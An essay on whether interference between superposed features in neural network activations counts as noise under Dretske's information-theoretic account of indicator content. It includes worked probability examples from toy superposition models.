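# Whether interference between features in a trained neural network counts as noise for what its activations indicate

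## Indicator content and features that share dimensions

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is its activation vector, written $h$. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, look for features in these vectors. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or containing a dog, whose value the network may encode. Layers often appear to encode more features than they have dimensions (a layer that produces 500 numbers has 500 dimensions). When features share dimensions, anyone who reads off the value of one also picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this interference, and quite often they also call it noise.

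Noise also matters to philosophers who try to explain how one thing can be about another. Many of them begin with indication. Smoke indicates fire, and the rings in a stump indicate the tree's age, because the smoke depends regularly on the fire and the rings on the years. A state's indicator content is what it indicates about the world, or about a network's input. Noise weakens the dependence between a state and what it indicates, and on a strict enough theory even a little noise can leave the state without that content. Interference may not be noise of this kind, because a trained network whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed produces the same activation vector every time it receives the same input.

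### When a signal carries information

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the most exact account of indication, and one of the strictest. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) condenses a book he published two years earlier. He started from the mathematical theory of communication, which engineers use to measure how much information a channel passes on. For instance, a throw of a fair die reduces six equally likely outcomes to one and so generates about 2.6 bits. But the engineers' quantities are averages, and Dretske wanted the content of a single signal, the information *that* something is the case, which can't be averaged.

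His definition therefore goes back to the probabilities from which engineers compute their averages. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1.$$

Here $s$ is whatever the signal is about, $F$ is a condition $s$ may be in, and $k$ is what the receiver already knows. Dretske's example is a car's fuel gauge. The gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left if and only if the probability of this, given the needle's position, is 1, so a probability of 0.99 is not enough. The second clause excludes whatever was certain before the signal arrived.

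A case from Andrea Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015) shows the role of $k$. Someone learns that John is neither at the gym nor at the office. The message carries the information that he is at the bar only if she already knew that he was at the gym, the office or the bar. A layer of a network has no obvious receiver with knowledge of its own, so $k$ can stay empty.

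A probability of 1 must also rest on a lawful dependence rather than on luck. Dretske points out that his thermometer carries information about the temperature of his room but not about that of another room that happens to be equally warm. The thermometer would not show 72°F unless his own room were at 72°F, but its reading does not depend on the other room. A trained network meets this condition because its activation vectors are computed arithmetically from its inputs.

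Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1, and the first concerns conjunctions. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that $s$ is $F$ and 0.91 probable that $s$ is $G$, and so carry both pieces of information. But the probability that $s$ is both can be as low as 0.82, so the signal might not carry the information that $s$ is $F$ and $G$. Dretske finds this unacceptable, and it is certainly odd.

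Chains of signals raise a similar problem. Dretske accepts the xerox principle: if $C$ carries the information that $B$, and $B$ carries the information that $A$, then $C$ carries the information that $A$. With a threshold of 0.9 the principle fails, because each link can have a probability of 0.91 while the probability of $A$ given $C$ is below 0.9. If the errors at each link are independent and never cancel out, the probability falls to about 0.83 after two such links and below 0.4 after ten. This matters for neural networks because a network with many layers is itself a long chain.

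His remaining reason is that any lower threshold is arbitrary, at least if information is to keep its tie to knowledge. Suppose someone draws a ball at random, without looking, from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. She cannot know that it is red, and Dretske asks why anyone should suppose that she has the information that it is red. This argument depends on the tie to knowledge, so a reader who wants information for some other purpose can reject it. The other two are harder to avoid. Raising the threshold to 0.999 does not help with them, because enough conjuncts or links will still bring the probability below it.

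Scarantino and others object that real signals hardly ever raise the probability of anything to 1, since, for example, a gauge's spring might always break. Dretske replies that some background conditions, which he calls channel conditions, count as fixed when we calculate the probabilities.

Certainty also means that information cannot be false. If the probability of fuel in the tank, given the needle's reading, is 1, then there is fuel in the tank. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs and sentences, however, can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean that she has measles only if she has it, whereas anyone can say "Colleen currently has measles" when she is well.

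A state that merely carries information cannot be wrong, so carrying information is weaker than representing, which requires the possibility of error. In the later version of Dretske's theory, as Stephen Stich summarizes it, a representation of $F$ is an indicator of $F$ that has acquired the function of indicating $F$. This function makes error possible. A fuel gauge with a stuck float still has the function of indicating fuel, so its needle can misrepresent an empty tank as half full, even though it then carries no information about fuel.

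The same gap exists under looser notions of information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) survey how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. The most permissive usage they describe is common in machine learning. It counts any internal state that depends statistically on something as representing it, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. They object that this usage provides no principle for identifying misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where things are. But her visual states depend on the stimulus as much as anyone else's do, so information alone does not mark them as mistaken. A network's activations could therefore carry the information that a text is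 in French without representing it as French. Whether they represent it as French depends in part on what the rest of the network does with them.

### Features as directions

The current picture of how features share dimensions comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Others had speculated about such sharing, but Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated it by training networks small enough to inspect completely.

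They assume that a network encodes each feature along a direction in the space of activation vectors. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". If $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on some input and $w_i$ is its feature direction, then the activation vector is a weighted sum:

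$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

The feature values can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text (deciding whether a sentence is in French takes more than a simple sum), but $h$ is a linear function of the feature values.

This equation holds exactly in the toy networks because the experimenters built them that way. For a trained language model it is a hypothesis, so *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation sign. The hypothesis has known exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites quantities that language models encode along curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions.

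To read feature $i$ back out of $h$, one projects $h$ onto $w_i$. The resulting number is the readout. Write $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ for the dot product of two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular and grows in size as they line up or point opposite ways. Then

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j.$$

The first term is the feature's own contribution, which equals $f_i$ if $w_i$ has length 1. The sum after it is the interference. Every other feature present on the input adds its value to the readout, scaled by how far its direction overlaps with $w_i$. Shi and colleagues' more general formula adds a term for anything in $h$ that the features leave out, including genuine randomness. That term is zero in the original model.

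The interference would vanish if all the feature directions were perpendicular, but a space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. On a sheet of paper, for example, one can draw two, and a third has to lean towards or away from at least one of them. So when a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, which is what superposition means, some feature directions must overlap however the network is trained. Training can still keep the overlaps small. Elhage and colleagues rely here on the geometric fact that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

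Overlap here means overlap between feature directions, and a neuron can respond to several features even when their directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that occupy one neuron each. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and each readout is as free of interference as before.

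Overlap spoils the readouts, but training still produces it because in most cases the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), and most patches of a photograph do not show a dog's head. An absent feature has the value zero, so it does not interfere with the readouts of other features.

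Elhage and colleagues showed the effect with five features of unequal importance and a layer of only two dimensions. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the five values into two numbers and then reconstruct them, using a final ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions spread like the corners of a pentagon.

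Suppose the five directions in the pentagon each have length 1 and exactly one feature is present, with value 1. Its own readout is 1. The two neighbouring features, both absent, get readouts of about 0.31, and the two on the far side get about −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. A small negative bias, a constant added before the ReLU, can remove the 0.31s as well, but it lowers the readouts of features that are present by the same amount.

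Readouts go wrong when features occur together. If two features that are not neighbours are both present with value 1, the absent feature between them gets a readout of 0.62, while the two present features get 0.19 each. With five independent features, each absent 90% of the time, the other four are all absent on about 66% of inputs for any given feature. If each is absent 99% of the time, the figure is 96%. Greater sparsity therefore makes the overlaps between features cause these errors less often, though the overlaps themselves don't change.

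During training, encoding another feature reduces the network's error on inputs that have that feature, but interference increases the error on other features. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by encoding more features than it has dimensions, because the added error always outweighs the reduction. A network with a ReLU can gain from doing so when the features are sparse. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that negative biases can suppress spurious activations only as long as the total interference stays bounded.

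### A fixed number that researchers call noise

Elhage and colleagues put "noise" in quotation marks when they first apply it to overlap, but they also describe real networks as "noisily simulating" larger ones in which every feature has its own dimension. The usage persisted, and Prieto and colleagues report that the standard picture treats interference as noise for the network to filter out. They think this picture fits sparse, weakly correlated features, because interference is then roughly uncorrelated with the feature being read. They reject it for features that tend to occur together. But even for sparse, weakly correlated features, interference can be uncorrelated with a feature only across many inputs, not on a single one.

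To apply Dretske's definition to a network, let $s$ be the input, $F$ the property of being in French, and $r$ the firing of the French readout, meaning that the readout exceeds some stated threshold. The firing carries the information that the input is in French if the probability of this, given the firing, is 1. For any one input, the weights fix every overlap $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ and the input fixes every feature value $f_j$, so the interference in the French readout is the same number on every run.

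The needle of a fuel gauge can tremble while the fuel level stays the same, so a reading can leave some doubt about how much is in the tank. The network has no such fluctuation, and it is unclear what could bring the probability below 1. Yet a readout of 0.62 for an absent feature hardly looks like a clean signal. Dretske's wording does little to resolve this. Where he explains how a chain of signals breaks down, he writes "noise" and then glosses it in parentheses as "equivocation", the uncertainty about the source that remains once the signal is fixed.

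## Noise and equivocation in a network without randomness

Noise and equivocation are different quantities, and a channel can have either one without the other. Let $S$ be the state of the source and $R$ the signal. The entropy of either, written $H$, is the average uncertainty about it in bits. A conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about one that remains after an observer learns the other. In these terms,

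$$\text{noise} = H(R \mid S), \qquad \text{equivocation} = H(S \mid R).$$

D'Alfonso (2012), in *An Overview of the Mathematical Theory of Communication*, describes noise as data that is received but was never sent, and equivocation as data that is sent but never received. A fuel gauge with a trembling needle is noisy, because even someone who knew the fuel level exactly could not predict the reading. A warning light that comes on whenever the tank holds less than ten litres produces equivocation, because even if the light never fails, a driver who sees it can't tell two litres from nine.

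The mutual information $I(S;R)$, which is the amount of information that source and signal share, ties the two together:

$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R) = H(R) - H(R \mid S).$$

Equivocation is the part of the source's entropy that doesn't reach the signal, and noise is the part of the signal's entropy that didn't come from the source. If source and signal swap roles, so do the two quantities. In *Equivocation*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, Krippendorff calls equivocation the logical complement of noise. He says it arises through classification, simplification or condensation, whenever a receiver no longer distinguishes signals that were different. None of these processes has to involve chance.

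Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives an example that D'Alfonso retells. Eight employees choose one of themselves at random for a task and send their boss a note with the name. The choice generates 3 bits. But they have agreed to write "Herman" if the choice falls on Barbara. The choice determines the note, so the noise is zero. Yet a boss who reads "Herman" is left with two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A quarter of all notes say "Herman", so the average equivocation is 0.25 bits, and 2.75 of the 3 bits get through. A trained network is more like these employees than like a gauge with a trembling needle, because it too follows a fixed rule that can give different inputs the same result.

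The book also defines noise separately. Adams (2003) explains in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* that the information a signal carries about a source is all the information generated at the receiving end minus the noise, which is whatever was generated there independently of the source. Suppose a company selects Susan from eight candidates and a clerk mistakenly enters "Tony" on the form. The entry generates 3 bits, just as "Susan" would have, but all 3 are noise.

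So the book distinguishes noise from equivocation, but the 1983 précis conflates them. The précis defines "noise" both as equivocation and as "degree of nomic independence" (independence of any lawful connection), which is closer to the book's definition. However, the argument in that passage depends on the probability of the original fact given the last signal in the chain, which is a matter of equivocation. Like Dretske, Adams conflates the two when he says that if a signal carries the information that Bush was elected, the noise about that fact is zero. A signal can carry this information and still vary for reasons unconnected with the election. Monmouth University's *Noise and Information Theory*, a set of lecture notes, equates the entropies of source and receiver whenever there is no noise, but this is true only of one-to-one codes. The employees' notes have an entropy of 2.75 bits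 and their source has 3 bits, although there is no noise.

### Which of the two Dretske's condition concerns

Dretske's definition constrains the probability that $s$ is $F$ given the signal, but not the probability of the signal given the source. It therefore concerns only equivocation about whether $s$ is $F$.

A noisy signal can satisfy the condition. Suppose a fuel gauge's needle wanders between the quarter mark and the half mark as long as there is any fuel, and drops to zero when there is none. The needle is nearly useless for judging how much fuel is left, but a reading of three eighths still carries the information that there is some. The note that says "Herman" involves no noise, but it fails the condition for "Herman was chosen", which has a probability of only 0.5 given the note. It does carry the information that either Herman or Barbara was chosen.

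The condition also applies to one signal at a time, whereas equivocation as engineers define it is an average over all signals. A note with the name "Susan" on it carries the information that Susan was chosen, even though the channel as a whole has 0.25 bits of equivocation. If a French readout fires for half of French texts and never for any other text, its firing carries the information that the text is in French. When it doesn't fire, the text may still be in French, so the average equivocation is above zero.

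Some critics deny that Dretske's definition has much to do with Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, finds the connection tenuous, and Timpson, in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, finds no legitimate connection at all. Lombardi, however, argues that Shannon's theory, correctly modified, can express much more than Dretske assumed. This dispute hardly affects the point about noise, because Dretske's definition requires only conditional probabilities. The equivocation about whether $s$ is $F$ is zero on a given signal exactly when the probability of $F$ given that signal is 1 or 0.

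### One feature as the source

The whole input $X$ determines the activation vector, every readout and every firing, so $H(h \mid X) = 0$. If $X$ is the source, the noise is therefore zero for each of these signals.

Suppose the source is now a single feature, such as being in French, and the signal is the French readout. A French recipe and a French obituary differ in their other features, which contribute different amounts of interference, so knowing that a text is in French doesn't determine its French readout. Given an input distribution over such texts, $H(\text{readout} \mid \text{feature})$ is therefore positive. This is noise by the definition above, even though nothing random happens inside the network.

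Whether $H(\text{feature} \mid \text{readout})$ is also positive depends on how large the interference is. Suppose that French texts give readouts between 0.8 and 1.2 and all other texts give readouts between −0.3 and 0.4. Interference spreads out the readouts within each group, but each readout still determines which group the text belongs to. So there is noise but no equivocation, and a firing at a threshold of 0.6 carries the information that the text is in French. If the interference on some English text adds up to 0.9, a firing no longer carries that information.

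The noise in such a readout has an unusual property. Write $R$ for the readout and $F$ for the value of the feature. Since the input fixes the readout, $H(R \mid X, F) = 0$, and therefore

$$H(R \mid F) = H(R \mid F) - H(R \mid X, F) = I(R; X \mid F).$$

The right-hand side is the information the readout gives about the input beyond what the feature's value gives. So every bit of noise relative to the feature is a bit of information about something else in the input, whereas the trembling of a fuel gauge's needle gives no further information about the tank.

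Montuschi (2017), in *There Is “Noise,” and Noise*, draws a distinction that fits this difference. Some noise is noise only in a context. A loud conversation, for example, is noise to someone reading philosophy but not to the people talking. Other noise, such as random fluctuation in a cell or an electronic circuit, is noise whatever anyone is trying to do. Interference is noise of the first kind, because the contribution that disturbs the French readout may come from the feature of being a recipe, and the value of that feature is the signal in the readout for recipes.

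Whether interference counts as noise thus depends on what one takes the source to be. Lombardi, Fortin and López (2016), in *Measurement, interpretation and information*, note that noise and equivocation in general depend on the source, the destination and the channel together. Chater goes further and argues that one can ascribe informational properties only relative to a choice of possible states and their probabilities. He thinks Dretske's failure to see this caused serious problems elsewhere in Dretske's theory. The consequence is milder for interference. To find out whether a firing carries the information that a text is in French, one only has to check whether any text in another language makes the readout fire, without deciding whether to call the interference noise.

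### How much of the input a layer preserves

A noiseless layer might still give different inputs the same activation vector, as the employees gave Herman and Barbara the same note. How often this happens mattered in a dispute about training. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that, after an initial phase, the layers of a network lose information about the input, and they conjectured that this compression helps networks generalise. They measured the mutual information between inputs and layers by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 bins and recording only which bin the output fell into.

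*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the true mutual information could not have behaved this way. The input fixes the layer $T$, so $H(T \mid X) = 0$ and the mutual information $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of the layer. If each neuron's activation function is also strictly monotone, meaning that a larger weighted sum always gives a larger output, distinct inputs get distinct activation vectors for almost every choice of weights. In that case, the mutual information is infinite when the inputs vary continuously, because exact real numbers can preserve arbitrarily small differences. When the inputs are discrete, it equals their entropy and stays the same as the weights change. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the correct value was 12 bits throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues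 repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the estimates converged on that value.

Strict monotonicity matters for the discrete case. With ReLUs, two inputs that make all the sums in a layer negative produce the same vector of zeros, so the layer has equivocation about the input.

Binning changes the quantity because it replaces the activation vector with a coarser signal. It creates equivocation by putting many vectors into the same bin, but it adds no noise, since the input still determines the bin. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates the effect of bin size with 512 inputs in four equally large classes, whose distinct activation vectors cluster by class. The true mutual information is 9 bits. The estimate is 0 if one bin contains all the vectors, 2 bits if each cluster fits into its own bin, and close to 9 bits if the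 bins are very small. The network is the same in all these cases, and the estimate measures how tightly the vectors cluster compared with the size of the bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues also studied networks in which they added random noise to the output of every hidden neuron. The noise makes $H(T \mid X)$ positive and also creates equivocation, because it makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart. One of their examples is a single neuron with the four inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3. If these are equally likely, their entropy is 2 bits. If training moves the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 so close together that the noise hides the differences between them, the mutual information falls to about 0.81 bits. Without the noise, it would stay at 2 bits however close the outputs came. Geiger points out that the spread of the added noise plays much the same role as the size of the bins.

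Computers store numbers with finite precision, so some loss of information may be real. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) trained networks whose neurons could take only a small number of values, so they could compute the mutual information exactly. In networks with the smooth tanh activation function, the last hidden layer lost information about the input during training. In networks with ReLUs, the hidden layers showed no such loss, but the output layer lost information in every experiment. These networks have equivocation about their inputs without any noise, and the coarseness comes from the networks themselves rather than from how the experimenter measures them. However, they also found that in larger networks with many neurons per layer, even low precision left enough distinct states to preserve all the information about the input.

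The result of Goldfeld and colleagues has an odd consequence for indicator content. If no two possible inputs share an activation vector, the exact vector determines which input the network received, and therefore everything that is true of that input. If the input is a French text with eleven commas, then on Dretske's definition the vector carries the information that it is in French and that it has eleven commas, provided that neither was certain beforehand. Interference matters only when the signal is less than the whole vector, such as one readout or one firing. But when researchers say that a feature direction stands for French, they mean to ascribe that content to such a partial signal, not to claim that the language could be worked out from the exact values of the whole vector.

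### Runs, inputs and networks

A conditional probability can be less than 1 only if something varies. Writers on interference use probabilities over repeated runs of one network on the same input, over different inputs to one network, and over different networks.

To estimate interference, theorists often draw the feature directions at random and prove that the overlaps will probably be small. They might show, for example, that interference stays below some bound in 99% of networks drawn this way. This does not imply that interference in any one network exceeds the bound 1% of the time, because the overlaps are fixed once the directions are drawn.

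The same holds for trained networks. Goldfeld and colleagues trained eight networks to recognise handwritten digits, each from different random starting weights, and reported 50 errors on average with a standard deviation of 4.6. The standard deviation measures how much the number of errors differs between the eight networks, not fluctuation within any one of them.

Suppose that one in every hundred fuel gauges a factory makes is stuck. A driver who knows only this about her gauge should be a little unsure whether to trust it. But her gauge either responds to the fuel in her tank or it doesn't, and on Dretske's theory that determines the information it carries. He insists that information is objective and exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. An engineer who hasn't examined a network's weights is in the same position as the driver. Her uncertainty about which network she has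 may be reasonable, but it doesn't change what the network's states depend on.

A deterministic network produces the same activations each time it runs on the same text, so its activations vary only when the text does. Feature values change from one text to the next, and the interference changes with them. The probability that a text is in French, given that the French readout fires, is below 1 exactly when texts in other languages that also make it fire have a positive probability. A deterministic network can therefore send a signal that fails Dretske's test. It remains to decide which texts to include and how much weight to give each.

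The probability that a text is in French, given the network's activations, can be between 0 and 1 even though the particular text the network receives either is in French or isn't. Likewise, the probability that a tank has fuel in it, given the gauge's reading, can be between 0 and 1 even though the tank either has fuel or doesn't. Dretske's definition fixes only the signal and what the receiver already knows. If it also fixed the state of the source, every signal would carry the information that any true thing about its source was true, and the definition would be useless.

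### Whether repeated runs really are identical

Language models often give different answers to the same question, mostly because of how they produce text. For each next token (a word or part of a word), the network computes a probability for every candidate, and a separate procedure then usually picks one at random. This choice happens after the network has computed its activation vectors for the text so far, so it can't disturb them. The chosen token then becomes part of the text that the network processes next. Random sampling therefore affects which inputs a network receives, but it adds no noise to the activations that a given input produces.

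A language model that always picks the most probable next word, instead of choosing at random, can still give different answers to the same text. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. The processors that run a language model split sums of thousands of terms into parts, and the split can depend on how many other requests they are handling at the same time. The same text can therefore produce slightly different activation vectors on different runs. If two candidates for the next word are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the answers may differ from then on.

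The premise that a fixed network always gives the same activations for the same input is not strictly true of many models as companies run them. If the source is the text alone, $H(h \mid X)$ is slightly above zero. This is ordinary noise, because the rounding differences between two runs on the same text carry no information about that text. Engineers can remove these differences by making the processors add the numbers in the same order every time. This leaves the weights and feature directions unchanged, and the interference remains, apart from any change in the last digits.

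The differences are usually much smaller than the interference, though not always negligible. A 16-bit number format common in language models keeps only two or three significant digits. Near the value 1, adjacent numbers in this format are less than 0.01 apart, whereas a single active neighbour in the pentagon of five features adds 0.31 to a readout. But rounding errors can build up over many layers. Experiments by Goldfeld and colleagues suggest that networks can tolerate a fair amount of internal noise. Their digit classifiers made 50 errors on average without noise, and also 50 when the noise in each hidden neuron had a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.2 the average was 86, and at 0.5 it was 2,200. However, these networks also had the noise during training, so they could adapt to it, and recognising digits is much simpler than producing text.

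Rounding affects whether a readout fires only when the readout is very close to the threshold. Suppose some English text gives a French readout just below it. With exact arithmetic the readout never fires for this text, but with rounding it may fire on one run in a thousand. Those rare firings would put the probability that a text is French, given a firing, slightly below 1, even if no other non-French text ever made the readout fire. Dretske could reply that the order of the additions is a channel condition, like the soundness of the gauge's spring, and hold it fixed. He would not need this reply if a gap wider than any rounding error separated the readouts of French texts from those of all other texts.

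## Small networks worked out in full

When a layer encodes only a few features, and each is either on or off, one can list every possible input and compute the probabilities exactly. Three arrangements from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues are small enough for this: two features in one dimension, three in a plane, and five in a plane. Such regular shapes are found in small networks. For very wide layers, theorists usually treat the overlaps statistically, as Guo, Liu and Gore explain in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026).

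In all three arrangements, a feature has the value 1 when on and 0 when off. Each feature is on with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and every feature direction has length 1. The arithmetic is exact. A readout can mislead by firing while the feature is off (a false alarm) or by not firing while the feature is on (a miss).

### Two features in one dimension

Two features can share a single dimension if their directions point opposite ways, so that one adds to the activation and the other subtracts from it:

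$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

The result is 1 if only feature 1 is on, −1 if only feature 2 is on, and 0 if both are on or neither is.

The number $h$ is also the readout of feature 1. If this readout fires when it is above 0, it fires only when $h = 1$, which requires feature 1 to be on. The probability that feature 1 is on, given a firing, is therefore 1. This holds for every value of $p$, even if the features are not independent, as long as the input distribution includes some inputs that produce a firing.

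The value $h = 0$ is less informative. Given $h = 0$, the probability that feature 1 is on is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2},$$

which is about 0.0001 when $p = 0.01$ and 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. So $h = 0$ doesn't carry the information that feature 1 is on, nor the information that it is off. It does carry the information that the two features have the same value.

At $p = 0.5$, the readout has 1 bit of noise relative to feature 1, because feature 2 shifts it half the time. The equivocation about feature 1 averages 0.5 bits, all of it from inputs with $h = 0$.

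When the two features share the dimension, feature 1 goes undetected whenever feature 2 is also on, which happens with probability $p$. Shi and colleagues compare this with giving feature 1 the whole dimension and dropping feature 2. Dropping feature 2 gives an expected squared error of $p$, whereas sharing gives $2p^2$, because both features are wrong whenever both are on. Sharing is better as long as $p$ is below one half. They also show that no purely linear decoder can account for more than half of the variance of either feature, however sparse the features are. An average score can therefore be mediocre even though every firing is unambiguous.

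Opposite pairs are common in larger toy networks too. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the features formed such pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

Misses do not violate Dretske's condition, although critics sometimes lump them together with false alarms. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objects that no real Geiger counter is fully efficient. Experimenters expect some false alarms and some misses, so by his reckoning a click would never meet the condition. But only the false alarms are a problem, because a counter that missed half of all alpha particles but never clicked without one would meet the condition at every click, like the French readout that fires for only half of French texts. Real counters do produce false alarms, so the example keeps some force against Dretske, but the misses add nothing to it.

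### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, overlap by −½ in each pair. The readout of feature 1 is then

$$f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(f_2 + f_3).$$

When feature 1 is on, its readout is 1 if neither other feature is on, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if both are. When feature 1 is off, its readouts in the same three cases are 0, −0.5 and −1.

Interference can only lower a readout here, so a firing above 0 guarantees that the feature is on, again under every input distribution that produces a firing. A miss occurs only if all three features are on, so the probability of missing feature 1 when it is on is $p^2$, or one in ten thousand at $p = 0.01$. The triangle misses less often than the opposite pair but fits fewer features per dimension, 1.5 instead of 2.

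The guarantee also holds beyond the triangle. If feature values are never negative and no two directions overlap positively, a feature that is off can't have a readout above 0. The sign of the interference therefore matters more for Dretske's condition than its size. The opposite pair, for example, has the largest possible negative overlap but produces no false alarms.

When all three features are on, the three directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when all three are off. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell these two inputs apart. The other six inputs all have different vectors, so the vector determines every feature except in this case. Given a vector of zeros, the probability that all three features are on is $p^3/(p^3 + (1-p)^3)$, which is about one in a million at $p = 0.01$ and one half at $p = 0.5$.

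### Five features in a plane

Four directions can fit in a plane without any positive overlap if they are arranged like the points of a compass. With five directions, the angles between neighbours add up to 360°, so at least one angle is 72° or less. The two directions on either side of it overlap by at least 0.309, and this positive interference makes false alarms possible.

In the regular pentagon from before, the overlap of feature 1 is 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the two far features. If $a$ of the neighbours and $b$ of the far features are on, the readout of feature 1 is

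$$f_1 + 0.309\,a - 0.809\,b.$$

When feature 1 is off, this is positive only if both far features are off and at least one neighbour is on. When feature 1 is on, it is positive unless both far features are on. Write $q$ for $1-p$. For a threshold of 0, the probability that feature 1 is on, given a firing, is then

$$P(f_1 = 1 \mid \text{firing}) = \frac{p\,(1-p^2)}{p\,(1-p^2) + q^3(1-q^2)}.$$

At $p = 0.01$ this is 0.34. When features are this rare, a firing nearly always comes from an input with a single feature on, and that feature is about equally likely to be feature 1 or either of its neighbours. With the same weights and threshold, the probability is 0.80 at $p = 0.5$.

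A firing is less trustworthy when features are sparser, even though sparsity is supposed to make superposition work, because feature 1 is less likely to be on in the first place. Its probability before the firing is 0.01 in the sparse case and 0.5 in the other. A firing multiplies the odds that feature 1 is on by about 51 when $p = 0.01$ and by only 4 when $p = 0.5$. It is therefore much stronger evidence in the sparse case, but not strong enough to make up for the lower starting probability.

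Raising the threshold to 0.4 removes most of the false alarms. One neighbour alone no longer triggers a firing, so a false alarm requires both neighbours to be on while the other three features are off. At $p = 0.01$ this happens on about one input in ten thousand, and the probability that feature 1 is on, given a firing, rises to 0.99. On Dretske's definition that still isn't enough. In his example, a woman sees Jimmy come through the door when it could have been his twin brother Johnny. Even if Johnny rarely comes home so early, she can't know it is Jimmy as long as Johnny remains a relevant possibility.

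A threshold of 0.7 eliminates false alarms. Interference contributes at most 0.618, when both neighbours are on and both far features are off, so the readout can exceed 0.7 only if feature 1 is on. Given a firing, the probability that feature 1 is on is therefore exactly 1 under every input distribution that produces a firing, regardless of $p$ and of whether the features are independent.

| Threshold | P(on given firing), $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | Missed when on, $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ |
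|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.01% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.95% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.99% | 18.8% | 62.5% |

The misses increase because one far feature is usually enough to pull the readout of feature 1 below the higher thresholds. The increase is small for sparse features. At $p = 0.01$, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 gives certainty and adds 0.04 percentage points of misses. At $p = 0.5$, the same step raises the misses from 37.5% to 62.5%.

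### Trading false alarms for misses

This trade-off appears in philosophical debates about whether evolution favours true beliefs. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between Cartesian reliability, which is high if what a creature believes is probably true, and Jamesian reliability, which is high if the creature probably believes something when it is true. A mouse that runs from anything that approaches will rarely overlook a cat, but most of its alarms are false, so it has high Jamesian reliability and low Cartesian reliability. A mouse that waits for whiskers and a smell of cat has fewer false alarms but will overlook a cat without whiskers. Which mouse does better depends on how many such cats there are and how much a mouse loses by running away.

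Dretske's condition requires a signal to have perfect Cartesian reliability but hardly any Jamesian reliability, since the signal only has to occur sometimes. The jumpy mouse's alarm doesn't carry the information that a cat is coming, even if it keeps the mouse alive. Similarly, the pentagon's readout with a threshold of 0 misses almost nothing at $p = 0.01$, but about two thirds of its firings are false alarms. A network might still do well with such a readout if false alarms do little harm.

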